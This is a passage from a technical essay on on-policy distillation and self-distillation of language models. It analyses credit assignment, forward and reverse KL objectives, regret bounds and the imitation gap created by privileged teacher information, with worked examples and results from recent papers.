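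Maximising the log-probability of success therefore optimises a mixture of pass@k over every $k$, while ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only the first term, pass@1. For a single prompt, both objectives push in the same direction, since anything that increases $p$ also increases every pass@k. Across many prompts, they differ because the factor $1/p$ gives more weight to harder prompts. A prompt with a 1% success rate gets a weight of 100, and one with a 50% success rate gets a weight of 2.

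Suppose a model solves two prompts with probabilities 0.90 and 0.01. Raising either probability by 0.10 increases the average pass@1 by 0.05. Raising the first has almost no effect on the average pass@16, because 16 attempts at that prompt already nearly always include a success. Raising the second increases the average pass@16 from 0.57 to 0.92.

Tajwar and colleagues turn this into a method that needs observed rewards. It averages the gradient over only the successful attempts, dividing by the number of successes rather than the number of attempts. With $N$ attempts per prompt, the average update contains the first $N$ terms of the series. A prompt with a 1% success rate and eight attempts therefore gets a weight of 7.7 instead of 100. A prompt on which every attempt fails still contributes nothing.

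Forward cross-entropy can improve the student on a prompt it rarely solves, because the teacher's probabilities don't depend on the student having succeeded. Under an ideal natural gradient step with a separate score for every response, the student's success rate on a prompt rises by $P_T - P_S$ per unit of step size $\eta$, where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's success rates. If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time, this is 0.59 for a student at 1% and 0.10 for one at 50%. Under the natural policy gradient, the rise is $P_S(1-P_S)$, or about 0.01 and 0.25, so the student improves more on the easier prompt. Forward cross-entropy's larger gains on hard prompts could plausibly raise pass@k, and Agrawal and colleagues use this connection to explain DistIL's results with repeated sampling. But these gains depend on the feedback making the teacher better than the student. If the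 teacher also solves the hard prompt only 1% of the time, $P_T - P_S$ is zero and the student gains nothing there.

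## Whole responses: credit for early tokens and the states a student visits

The guarantee that a forward-KL step raises the reward rests on treating a whole response as a single choice from a list. But a language model chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens in a row, and each one affects the text that follows. A token can look harmless when the student writes it and still cause errors later. A teacher's higher reward can also come from situations that the student rarely reaches, in which case copying the teacher may not help.

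### Two parts of the gradient

An on-policy distillation loss depends on the parameters in two ways. They set the student's next-token probabilities in each state, and they also determine which states the student reaches. Write $D_t$ for the mismatch between student and teacher in state $s_t$. With the teacher held fixed, the gradient of the total mismatch is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta D_t\Big]}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k>t} D_k\Big]}_{\text{future credit}}.$$

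The local term corrects the student's predictions in the states it visited but doesn't account for how the student reached them. The future-credit term is a policy gradient that treats later disagreement as negative reward. It makes a token less likely if student and teacher tend to disagree more after that token than after the alternatives. The inner sum starts after position $t$ because $y_t$ can't affect the mismatch at that position or earlier, so those terms average to zero, as a baseline does.

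Agrawal and colleagues point out that SDPO and OPSD keep only the local term. Ordinary automatic differentiation also computes only this term, since it treats the sampled text as fixed data. DistIL keeps both terms.

In the program `range(1, n + 1)`, which should have stopped before n, nearly all the disagreement was at the plus sign, where the reverse KL was 1.15. The future-credit term also penalizes every token before the plus, including `n`, for this disagreement, even though the corrected program, `range(1, n)`, contains the same `n`. This error is noise in a single attempt, but it averages out over many because programs that continue correctly after `n` receive a low penalty.

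For reverse KL, there is a neat way to see what future credit changes. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that the full gradient is the same as a local gradient towards a different teacher. If $q(a)$ is the real teacher's probability of token $a$, and $K(a)$ is the reverse KL that the student can expect over the rest of the response after writing $a$, the new teacher is

$$\tilde q(a) \propto q(a)\,e^{-K(a)}.$$

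The paper calls this a "future agreement bias" because it favours tokens after which the student and the teacher agree. Agreement isn't the same as success, so the bias can help or hurt.

### An example where the two gradients disagree

Agrawal and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that dropping future credit can lead to a worse policy. Their example has two steps, each with three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The reward is 1 if the first action is $b$ and 0 otherwise. The table gives the teacher's probabilities and what the student can do.

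| State | Teacher ($a$ / $b$ / $c$) | Student |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Can change the probability of $a$, but $b$ and $c$ stay equal |
| After $a$ | 0.25, 0.73, 0.02 | Can change the probability of $a$, but $b$ and $c$ stay equal |
| After $b$ or $c$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Always 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The student starts with equal probabilities everywhere. At the first step it already matches the teacher, so the local gradient does not change that step, and the expected reward stays at 1/3.

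The future-credit term also counts what happens after $a$. There the teacher strongly prefers $b$ to $c$, and the student can't reproduce that preference. Its lowest possible reverse KL in that state is $\ln 2$, which it reaches by choosing $a$ half the time. So $K(a) = \ln 2$, while $K(b) = K(c) = 0$. The new teacher for the first step multiplies the probability of $a$ by $e^{-\ln 2} = 1/2$. After normalization, the probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, so the student ends up choosing $b$ with probability 2/5.

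Agrawal and colleagues conclude that local credit is strictly suboptimal, and in this example it is. But the teacher also chooses $b$ only a third of the time, so it too scores 1/3. The student trained with the full gradient beats its teacher only because the action it learned to avoid happened to earn nothing. Moving the reward from $b$ to $a$ wouldn't change the training, because the loss never uses the reward. The student trained with the local gradient would still score 1/3, but the one trained with the full gradient would score 1/5. The example proves that the two gradients can lead to different policies, but not that the full one is better in general.

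The difference also depends on the student's limited capacity. If the student could match the teacher after $a$, $K(a)$ would eventually reach 0, and training with either gradient would end at 1/3.

*GR-OPD* (2026) gives an example in which looking ahead does favour the right answer. The teacher's feedback on the first action favours the wrong option, B, but summing the feedback over the whole response gives more credit to the action that leads to the correct response, A. Summing is most useful when the teacher and student reason in different styles, because the teacher's feedback on a single early token may then be a poor indication of where the student's response is heading. As in the example of Agrawal and colleagues, though, the objective doesn't include correctness, so the sum helps only if the teacher's later feedback is more reliable than its early feedback.

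### The noise problem, and one ablation

Most methods drop future credit because it is noisy. Many of them score only the tokens that the student actually wrote, using the log-ratio $A_k = \log\big(q(y_k\mid s_k)/\pi(y_k\mid s_k)\big)$ at position $k$. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the possible updates as one family:

$$\hat g_\gamma = \sum_t\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}A_k\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t), \qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

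With $\gamma = 0$, a token's credit depends only on the disagreement at that token, and with $\gamma = 1$ it also includes every later disagreement at full size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a disagreement 100 tokens later counts for about 37% of its full size. Discounting can reduce noise but, according to the survey, it has a drawback. It changes what the training optimises, whereas a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

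*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the noise in the two extremes. If the log-ratios and gradients are bounded, the worst-case variance for a response of $T$ tokens grows as $T^2$ for the local estimator and as $T^4$ for the full one. These are upper limits, and real gradients may be much less noisy, but in a toy experiment in the same paper, larger values of $\gamma$ also produced more variance and less stable training.

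Agrawal and colleagues found a version of this problem in DistIL: performance got worse on long responses because the sum of future losses grows with length and makes the gradient very large. They divide the sum by the number of remaining tokens. With a loss of 0.3 per token, the future losses for the first token of a 1,000-token response add up to about 300, and the division reduces this to about 0.3. This keeps training stable, but the update is no longer the gradient of the loss that DistIL is meant to minimise. The division also makes the future-credit term much weaker for early tokens, which the term is supposed to help.

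To test whether the term helps, Agrawal and colleagues trained DistIL without it on materials science questions. The full method stayed ahead throughout training, and its accuracy fluctuated less. The smaller fluctuations are a little surprising given the variance bounds. Dividing by length may remove most of the extra noise, or accuracy may be steady even when individual gradients aren't.

They call full credit assignment the key driver of the gains. That seems too strong, because the comparison covers only one domain and is shown as a plot without a numerical gap. In that domain, materials science, DistIL had almost no final advantage over SDPO on Qwen3-8B (76.2% against 75.9%), even though SDPO has no future-credit term. SDPO also uses a different loss, so this result doesn't contradict the ablation, but it makes it hard to say how much of DistIL's performance elsewhere comes from future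 credit.

### A better teacher can still mislead

Future credit concerns which tokens to blame. A separate problem is that the teacher gap $\Delta$ describes what happens in the states the teacher visits, while a small update changes behavior in the states the student visits.

To see this, let $A^\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ when the student finishes the response itself. Along any complete response, these advantages add up to the final reward minus the student's expected reward at the start, because the student's expected reward at each point in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Averaging over the responses of another policy $\pi'$ gives the *performance-difference identity*:

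$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,y_t)\Big].$$

If $\pi'$ is the teacher $q$, the left side is $\Delta$, so the gap is the total advantage of the teacher's actions in the states that the *teacher* visits.

Sabbaghi and colleagues work out what a small forward-KL update does instead. Their update moves the student's distribution in every state slightly towards the teacher's. If $\pi^+$ is the new student and $\eta$ the step size, their equation 5.2 states that in every state

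$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^+(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

After a small step, the student still visits nearly the same states, so to first order the change in reward is $\eta$ times the total advantage of the teacher's actions in the states the *student* visits. This total can be negative even if $\Delta$ is large and positive.

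Suppose a maths problem has two approaches, L and R. The student picks L with probability 0.1 and succeeds with it 10% of the time. The teacher picks L with probability 0.9 and succeeds with it 90% of the time. Both succeed half the time with R. The student's expected reward is $0.1\times0.1 + 0.9\times0.5 = 0.46$, and the teacher's is $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.5 = 0.86$.

| State | Average advantage of the teacher's actions | Student gets there | Teacher gets there |
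|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approach | −0.32 | 100% | 100% |
| Working on L | +0.80 | 10% | 90% |
| Working on R | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| **Total, weighted by visits** | | **−0.24** | **+0.40** |

The teacher's choice of L is bad advice for this student, who usually fails on L. The teacher's advice on how to *carry out* L is very good, but it has little effect at first because the student chooses L only a tenth of the time. The teacher's overall score is so high because it chooses L 90% of the time.

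If every state moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the teacher, the student picks L with probability $0.1 + 0.8\eta$ and succeeds on L with the same probability. The expected reward is

$$J(\eta) = (0.1+0.8\eta)^2 + 0.5\,(0.9-0.8\eta) = 0.46 - 0.24\eta + 0.64\eta^2.$$

It falls to about 0.44 at $\eta \approx 0.19$, returns to its starting value at $\eta = 0.375$ and reaches 0.86 at $\eta = 1$. A student that copied the teacher completely would do very well, but one that stopped before $\eta = 0.375$ would do worse than it did at the start. This happens with forward KL, no noise, and a separate adjustable score for every action in every state.

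Sabbaghi and colleagues prove the general claim with a similar task that has a safe route and a difficult one. When the parameter in their example is 0.1, the student succeeds 82% of the time and the teacher 90%, but the reward initially falls at a rate of 0.56 per unit of $\eta$. They remedy this by weighting each of the teacher's actions by its advantage, which requires an observed reward.

Adding future credit doesn't solve this problem. In the L/R example, the cross-entropy between teacher and student is 2.08 on L and 0.69 on R, so DistIL's future-credit term pushes the student away from L. That reduces the initial fall from 0.24 to about 0.19 per unit of $\eta$, but the local pull towards L is much stronger. (This calculation applies DistIL's gradient to the example, with natural gradient steps. It isn't in either paper.)

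### Why this doesn't contradict Proposition 4

By Proposition 4, a natural gradient step on forward cross-entropy changes the reward by $\eta\Delta$, which would be $+0.40\eta$ here. The actual change differs because the proof in the appendix moves the probabilities of *whole responses* towards the teacher's, as if each response were a single action.

When we mix whole responses, a student that follows the teacher into L also finishes L as the teacher would. At $\eta = 0.1$, the mixture is 90% student responses and 10% teacher responses. It picks L 18% of the time, and half of those responses come from the teacher, so the success rate on L is 50%. The overall reward is $0.46 + 0.1\times0.40 = 0.50$. If we instead mix in each state separately, the student also picks L 18% of the time but succeeds there only 18% of the time, and the reward falls to 0.44.

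Di and colleagues give the general rule in their analysis of students with several teachers. When a policy is a mixture of whole-response distributions, its next-token distribution in a state is a weighted average of the sources' distributions, and each source's weight is the probability that it wrote the text so far. In the example, the teacher and the student are equally likely to be the source on L. On R the source is almost certainly the student, so the mixture stays close to the student's distribution. The teacher therefore has the most influence on a whole-response mixture in states that the teacher visits and the student doesn't.

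For responses with more than one token, the proof applies to training on text the teacher wrote, but DistIL trains on text the student wrote. The guarantee also holds for DistIL if the teacher and student visit the same states equally often, or if the response is a single choice, but not in general.

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how often real teachers give this kind of bad advice. They took 512 maths responses from Qwen3-1.7B, replaced one token in each with the teacher's most likely token, and let the student finish the response. The external teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For self-distillation, the teacher was the student itself with privileged information in its prompt.

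| Teacher | Token replaced | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Random | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| External | Largest disagreement | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Self-distilled | Random | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Self-distilled | Largest disagreement | 9.0% | 9.6% |

The teacher's tokens did harm about as often as they helped, even where the two models disagreed most. Each of these differences is at most six responses out of 512, so the data are consistent with no average effect.

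I wouldn't read too much into the exact rates.

 

Sabbaghi and colleagues report no control in which the student rewrites the ending after its own token, so the rewriting alone may have flipped some answers. The teacher also supplies only one token, and it may help more by writing a whole paragraph. Still, the result fits the theory that a stronger model's preferred next token isn't necessarily a good one for a weaker model that has to finish the response.

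### A pull towards predictable text

When the loss is cross-entropy, future credit can also push the student towards states where the teacher's entropy is low, even if the student already matches the teacher perfectly. Cross-entropy includes the teacher's entropy, which doesn't affect the gradient at a fixed prefix. But the future-credit term also changes which prefixes the student reaches, and the teacher is much less certain at some than at others. The student can therefore lower its loss by reaching prefixes where the teacher is more certain.

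Agrawal and colleagues don't discuss this effect, and the following calculation is an illustration that isn't in their paper. Suppose the teacher chooses between two branches with equal probability. One branch has a single possible continuation and the other has four equally likely ones. The student already copies the teacher on both branches, so its later cross-entropy is 0 on the predictable branch and $\ln 4$ on the varied one. If it picks the predictable branch with probability $p$, its total loss is

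$$\tfrac12\ln\frac1p + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{1-p} + (1-p)\ln 4.$$

A student that matches the teacher has $p = 0.5$ and a loss of 1.39, but the minimum loss is 1.18, at $p \approx 0.76$. Minimising DistIL's loss with the full gradient would therefore move this student away from the teacher.

Whether this helps depends on which branch has the correct answers. If only the predictable branch is correct, the success rate rises from 50% to 76%, and if only the varied branch is correct, it falls to 24%. Models are often more certain when they are right, so the pull toward predictable branches may help on average. But repetitive text is also very predictable. A student that avoids varied branches also produces fewer different solutions, which could hurt it when users sample several answers.

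Without the division by length, training would also push the student towards short responses, since every extra token adds a loss that is zero or positive. Dividing by the number of remaining tokens removes most of this effect but leaves the preference for predictable text. In the example, only one token remains after the choice of branch, so the division changes nothing.

In principle, a simple fix is to use forward KL in the future-credit term. A student that matched the teacher would then have zero later loss on either branch, and $p$ would stay at 0.5. However, DistIL would need the teacher's probabilities, not just sampled tokens.

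Reverse KL can have the opposite bias when the student learns from more than one teacher. Di and colleagues show that the best student then gives each whole response a probability proportional to a weighted geometric average of the teachers' probabilities for it. This gives a token a higher probability if it has many reasonable, spread-out continuations.

In their example, one teacher is an expert with weight 0.9 that chooses the correct first token with probability 0.99. After a correct start the expert is nearly certain about each later token, but after a wrong start it picks between two tokens with equal probability. The other teacher has weight 0.1 and always picks evenly. For a one-token response, the combined target gives the correct token a probability of 0.98. Each additional token shifts the odds towards the wrong start by about 6%, so by their formula the target prefers the wrong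 first token from 68 tokens onwards. Local updates would keep the correct first token's probability at 0.98 for any length.

This matters even with one external teacher, because Di and colleagues treat a penalty for moving away from the initial model as a second teacher. Without that penalty, reverse KL with a single teacher has no bias of this kind if the student can represent the teacher.

### What the regret bound covers

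A step that lowers the reward may not matter much if the student does well in the end. Agrawal and colleagues prove a guarantee about the end of training, in the tradition of DAgger. After $n$ rounds, the final student $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\bar\sigma^2\,\frac{HC}{2}}\,\Big(\frac{2C_0}{n}\Big)^{1/4} + \frac{\mu HC}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2C_0}{n}},$$

where the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a numerical constant. The other constants describe the task and the two models:

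- $H$ is the maximum length of a response.
- $C$ is the largest ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, over every token, state and round.
- $C_0$ is the largest forward KL between teacher and initial student in any state.
- $\bar\sigma^2$ measures how much the expected reward varies with the teacher's own random choices. It is zero for a deterministic teacher.
- $\mu$ is the largest change in expected reward that one arbitrary action can cause if the teacher takes over afterwards. It plays the same role as $u$ in DAgger's bound.

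Both terms shrink slowly as training goes on. Halving the term with $\mu$ takes four times as many rounds, and halving the term with $\bar\sigma^2$ takes sixteen times as many.

The number of rounds this bound requires is far from practical. Suppose responses are 1,000 tokens long, the teacher is deterministic, $\mu = 1$ and $C = 10$, which means that the student never gives the teacher's token a probability below 0.1. Then $C_0$ can be as large as $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes more than 11 billion rounds, before counting the hidden constant. Agrawal and colleagues argue that $C$ should be finite because teacher and student are versions of the same model. That is reasonable, but $C$ is a maximum, and the reason for using feedback is to get large corrections. If an error message makes one token 1,000 times as likely in one state, $C$ is at least 1,000.

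The theorem also covers a variant of DistIL, not the algorithm from the experiments. In the variant, each state has its own separate distribution, and the update at state $s$ is

$$\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a\mid s)}\Big).$$

This update is purely local, with no future-credit term, so the bound does not cover the part of DistIL that Agrawal and colleagues consider most important. The teacher is also fixed, whereas a self-distilled teacher usually changes as the student does.

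The proof shows that each update multiplies the forward KL in a state by at most $1-\eta$ and adds an error of at most $\eta^2C^2/2$. After enough rounds, the student and teacher are close in every state, and a known result from imitation learning then bounds the reward. However, the proof applies the update to every state in every round, while the algorithm updates only the states that the student has just visited. A language model almost never visits the same long prefix twice, so it would have to generalise from the prefixes it has visited, which the theorem doesn't cover.

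This is consistent with the L/R example. A student that keeps moving towards the teacher in both states is worse for a while than when it started, but eventually reaches 0.86.

### How much data reverse KL needs

Liu and colleagues ask a statistical question about reverse KL. How close can a student get to its teacher after seeing $T$ responses, if it may not be able to copy the teacher exactly? They consider a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and prove bounds of the form

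$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) \;\le\; C_{\text{app}}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) + C_{\text{est}}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T},$$

which hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here KL compares whole responses, $C_{\text{app}}$ is the price of a student that can't match the teacher, and $C_{\text{est}}$ determines how much data the learner needs.

Their algorithm deals with a failure of the usual on-policy losses, which can reject a good policy because of errors in states that it would rarely visit. It weights the loss at each prefix by

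$$\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\text{probability that the candidate writes this prefix}}{\text{probability that the current student writes it}}\Big\}.$$

If the current student reaches a prefix 50% of the time and the candidate reaches it 1% of the time, the candidate's errors there get a weight of 0.02. The algorithm caps these weights at 1 so that rare prefixes don't dominate the estimate. It also caps the total loss of each response at 1, and gradually shifts probability towards candidates with low losses.

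With these corrections, both constants are of order $B$, which is small when the disagreement isn't concentrated in a few responses. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for both constants in the worst case. $B$ can grow with the length of the response, so the bound can still depend on length.

The guarantee can still be weak for small students. Suppose the best candidate has a reverse KL of 0.01 to the teacher and $B$ is 50. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee then allows a reverse KL of 0.5, up to a constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, the student's and teacher's expected rewards differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.5 here, so a student could satisfy the bound and still lose half the available reward.

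The amount of data needed also depends on how much of the teacher's output the learner can see. With the teacher's full next-token distribution, it needs about the same number of responses whether the student or the teacher generates them. With only the probability of the token that was written, teacher-written responses still work well, under the stronger assumption that no candidate gives a response more than $e^{B_\infty}$ times the teacher's probability. Student-written responses can be much less efficient in this case, because the teacher may give a high probability to a token that the student never samples. With $B_\infty = 10$, a large vocabulary and many candidates, the lower bound implies about 2,000 times as much data in the worst case, ignoring constants.

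Self-distillation is in the better position because the teacher is the same model, so its full distribution is available at every token. SDPO keeps much of this information in its top 100 tokens and tail, while methods that use only the log-ratio of the sampled token discard most of it. On-policy sampling also matters less in this result than in the experiments, because with full distributions the teacher's own text is enough to reach the optimal rate. But Liu and colleagues count responses, not computation, and their algorithm has to evaluate every candidate policy after every response. That is impossible for all the possible settings of a neural network, and they leave a practical version to future work.

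## What the teacher sees and the student cannot

The guarantees described so far treat the teacher as one fixed distribution for each prompt. But a self-distilled teacher also depends on feedback that the student is not given, so the same text can come with several different teachers. The student has only one distribution to match them all, so it learns their average, which can be much worse than any of them.

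### Averaging over hidden feedback

Take a single prefix, and let $q_f(a)$ be the teacher's probability of token $a$ after reading feedback $f$. With forward cross-entropy, the average loss over the possible feedback is

$$\mathbb{E}_f\Big[-\sum_a q_f(a)\log\pi(a)\Big] = -\sum_a \bar q(a)\log\pi(a), \qquad \bar q(a) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[q_f(a)\big].$$

This is just the cross-entropy to $\bar q$, so the best student is the mixture of the teachers. With reverse KL, the average runs over the teachers' log-probabilities instead:

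$$\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q_f(a)}\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,g) - \log Z, \qquad g(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\mathbb{E}_f[\log q_f(a)]}.$$

Under reverse KL, the best student is $g$, the normalised geometric mean of the teachers. A geometric mean is small if any of its terms is close to zero, so this student favours tokens that no teacher gives a probability near zero.

The two averages also give different weight to rare feedback. Suppose three-quarters of the demonstrations for a problem use method A, the rest use method B, and each teacher follows its demonstration 99% of the time. The mixture uses method B 25.5% of the time, but the geometric mean uses it only 9% of the time. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for maths, describes an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which each teacher read a randomly chosen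 correct attempt. Pass@1 rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, as expected if the rarer methods were disappearing.

### A student that stops looking things up

Suppose users ask a model questions such as which of two towns was larger in 1880. The model can search, which always leads to the right answer, or guess, which is right half the time. Before training, it searches 90% of the time. The teacher has the right answer in its prompt, so it almost never searches.

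| | First town | Second town | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Teacher when the first town is right | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Teacher when the second town is right | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Student after forward cross-entropy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| Student after reverse KL | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 52.4% |

The teachers disagree about the towns, and averaging cancels out their disagreement. They agree that there is no need to search, and the student learns this. If the teachers never searched, both students would end at exactly 50%. More training doesn't help, because the loss is already at its minimum.

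The teacher gap $\Delta$ is positive here, at 0.04. But a small natural gradient step on forward cross-entropy lowers the student's accuracy by 0.445 per unit of step size, because it moves the student towards the mixture, which is right only 50.5% of the time. When the feedback is hidden from the student, such a step improves accuracy only if the mixture is more accurate than the student. It isn't enough for each informed teacher to be more accurate.

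Reverse KL can do better if the teachers give the wrong answer a very low probability. For example, if they give the wrong town a probability of 0.0001 and still search 1% of the time, the geometric mean searches a third of the time and is right 67% of the time. The mixture is still right 50.5% of the time.

### The imitation gap

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem in robots and game-playing agents. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove the mixture result for cross-entropy and call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the *imitation gap*. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student can see only one step ahead. The student should pick a direction and turn round if it doesn't find the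 goal. If it learns by imitating the teacher, it instead moves left or right at random at each step until it sees an end. When each end is ten steps away, reaching the goal takes 19 steps on average with the better strategy and 91 with the imitated one.

Another of their examples shows why reinforcement learning can struggle to repair the damage done by imitation. There are four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which an agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. A student that imitates the teacher picks among these three and gets an average reward of −0.67. Reinforcement learning would then have to start from a policy that never tries the code.

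*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) attributes the problem to missing demonstrations, arguing that an informed expert has no reason to explore, so the student never sees exploration. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) gives a more general condition. Distillation goes wrong where the expert acts very differently in situations that look alike to the student.

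Even so, distilling an informed expert is often a good idea. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared it with direct reinforcement learning on simulated walking robots. The expert had access to the robot's exact state, while the student saw only recent images. In their theoretical model, distillation is competitive when each action has a predictable result, but random results can cause an error that no amount of training removes. Distillation also became less competitive in their experiments as they added noise to the motors.

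They also show that if total reward lies between 0 and 1, an ideal imitator loses at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the probability that its best guess about the hidden state is wrong. For ten decisions with a 1% chance of error at each, the loss is at most 0.2. In the town example, the best guess is wrong half the time, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

Song and colleagues also found that an expert trained with extra motor noise could be a better teacher than one trained for the robot's actual conditions, so the teacher with the highest reward isn't always the best to copy.

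### Leakage: when the student memorises what it can't see

Unlike a town's population, the solution to a maths problem follows from the problem, so a student that reasons well enough can work it out. Robert and Qader generalise this into a rule that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when the student is in use. They borrow an example from self-driving cars, where a teacher that knows the exact layout of a scene can train a student that uses a camera, because the image shows most of that layout.

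A student that can't work out the solution may memorise it. Privileged information *leaks* when the student learns shortcuts that depend on the teacher's information and don't carry over to new problems. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual symptom as a quick early gain followed by a slow decline. It explains this with a result from Yang and colleagues about the mutual information between the next token and the privileged information, given the prompt and the text so far. With forward KL, this mutual information is exactly the average mismatch that remains when the student equals the mixture of the teacher's distributions over the possible privileged information. The paper concludes that no student can match the teacher, whatever its capacity.

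That conclusion holds only if the same prompt can come with different privileged information. In a dataset with one reference solution per problem, the problem determines the solution and the mutual information is zero. A large enough student could then match the teacher exactly on every training problem by memorising the solutions, and still fail on new ones. The training loss doesn't show whether a student has memorised the solutions or learned to reason.

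DemoPSD tries to limit leakage by moving the target towards the student wherever the two disagree. The target is proportional to $q^{1-\alpha}\pi^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ rises with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between teacher and student up to a fixed cap. With reverse KL and the current student as $\pi$, this multiplies the log-ratios at that position by $1-\alpha$. On science questions, Li and colleagues report up to 4.2% higher accuracy than the methods they compared it with. But large disagreement can also come from a student's mistake. In the Python example with `range(1, n + 1)`, student and teacher disagreed most at the mistaken plus sign, so DemoPSD would weaken this correction more than any other in the program.

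### Better teachers that the student can't copy

Search agents provide a real version of the town example. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving an agent based on Qwen3-8B short pieces of evidence from the web, and in a further test the answer as well, on 50 training questions.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
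| Question only | 46% | 17.7 |
| Question and evidence | 82% | 3.5 |
| Question, evidence and answer | 96% | 2.4 |

The informed agent is a far better teacher as measured by $\Delta$, but it succeeds by skipping the searches that the student needs. Wu and colleagues then trained a student to match this teacher, which sees the evidence. After 50 steps on hard search questions, the student took 30.9 turns per question and scored 11.8%, while a student trained with GRPO took 36.1 turns and scored 12.8%. The one-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the imitation gap predicts the shorter searches.

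In maths, the counterpart of searching is stopping to reconsider. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, examined the log-ratio of teacher to student probability for each token in a model's answers to contest problems. The teacher was given a verified solution with feedback, so the log-ratio, called the *pointwise mutual information*, measures how much more likely the solution makes the token. The solution raised the probability of words such as "Given" and "holds", and lowered that of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". If the probability of "Wait" falls from 0.05 to 0.001, its log-ratio is −3.9, and SDPO would train the student to write it less often. Averaging over different solutions doesn't help, because any solution tends to lower the teacher's probability for such words.

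According to Robert and Qader, Kim and colleagues found the same effect in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). The informed teacher expressed less uncertainty, the student learned to do the same, and the student's performance on unfamiliar problems collapsed. Robert and Qader also report that Kaur and colleagues found privileged information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models tuned to follow instructions.

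Shen and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing the signal. They kept GRPO's reward and added a term that pushed the student away from the informed teacher and switched off when the teacher's entropy fell too far. On five models, the best average accuracy was 2.1 to 11.5 points higher than with GRPO alone. This supports their view that the teacher's signal has the wrong sign on some important tokens, at least in maths.

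But hesitation isn't always useful. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a GRPO-trained model answering a chemistry question wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated one calculation four times and chose the wrong option after 5,549 tokens. The SDPO-trained model chose the right one in 764. Across their science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's responses were less than a third as long on average and usually more accurate. Losing words like "Wait" probably does the most harm on problems where the first approach tends to fail.

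### Teachers that are no better informed in practice

Self-distillation can also fail because the extra information doesn't make the teacher any better. If so, there is no imitation gap to close, and any improvement must come from something else.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested this for OPSD on maths. The teacher's prompt contained the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. They also switched the teacher's thinking mode on or off, while the student always trained with it off. The table gives average accuracy on three maths contests for Qwen3-8B.

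| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in its prompt | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| On | Correct | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| On | None | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| On | Another problem's | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Off | Correct | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Off | None | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Off | Another problem's | 64.9% | 19.1% |

In most rows, the choice of solution shown to the teacher makes almost no difference. It matters when a thinking teacher trains a student that is tested with thinking off, and in that case showing no solution works best. Over 18 combinations of model, teacher and test mode, the correct solution gave the best average in only three, each time by less than a point.

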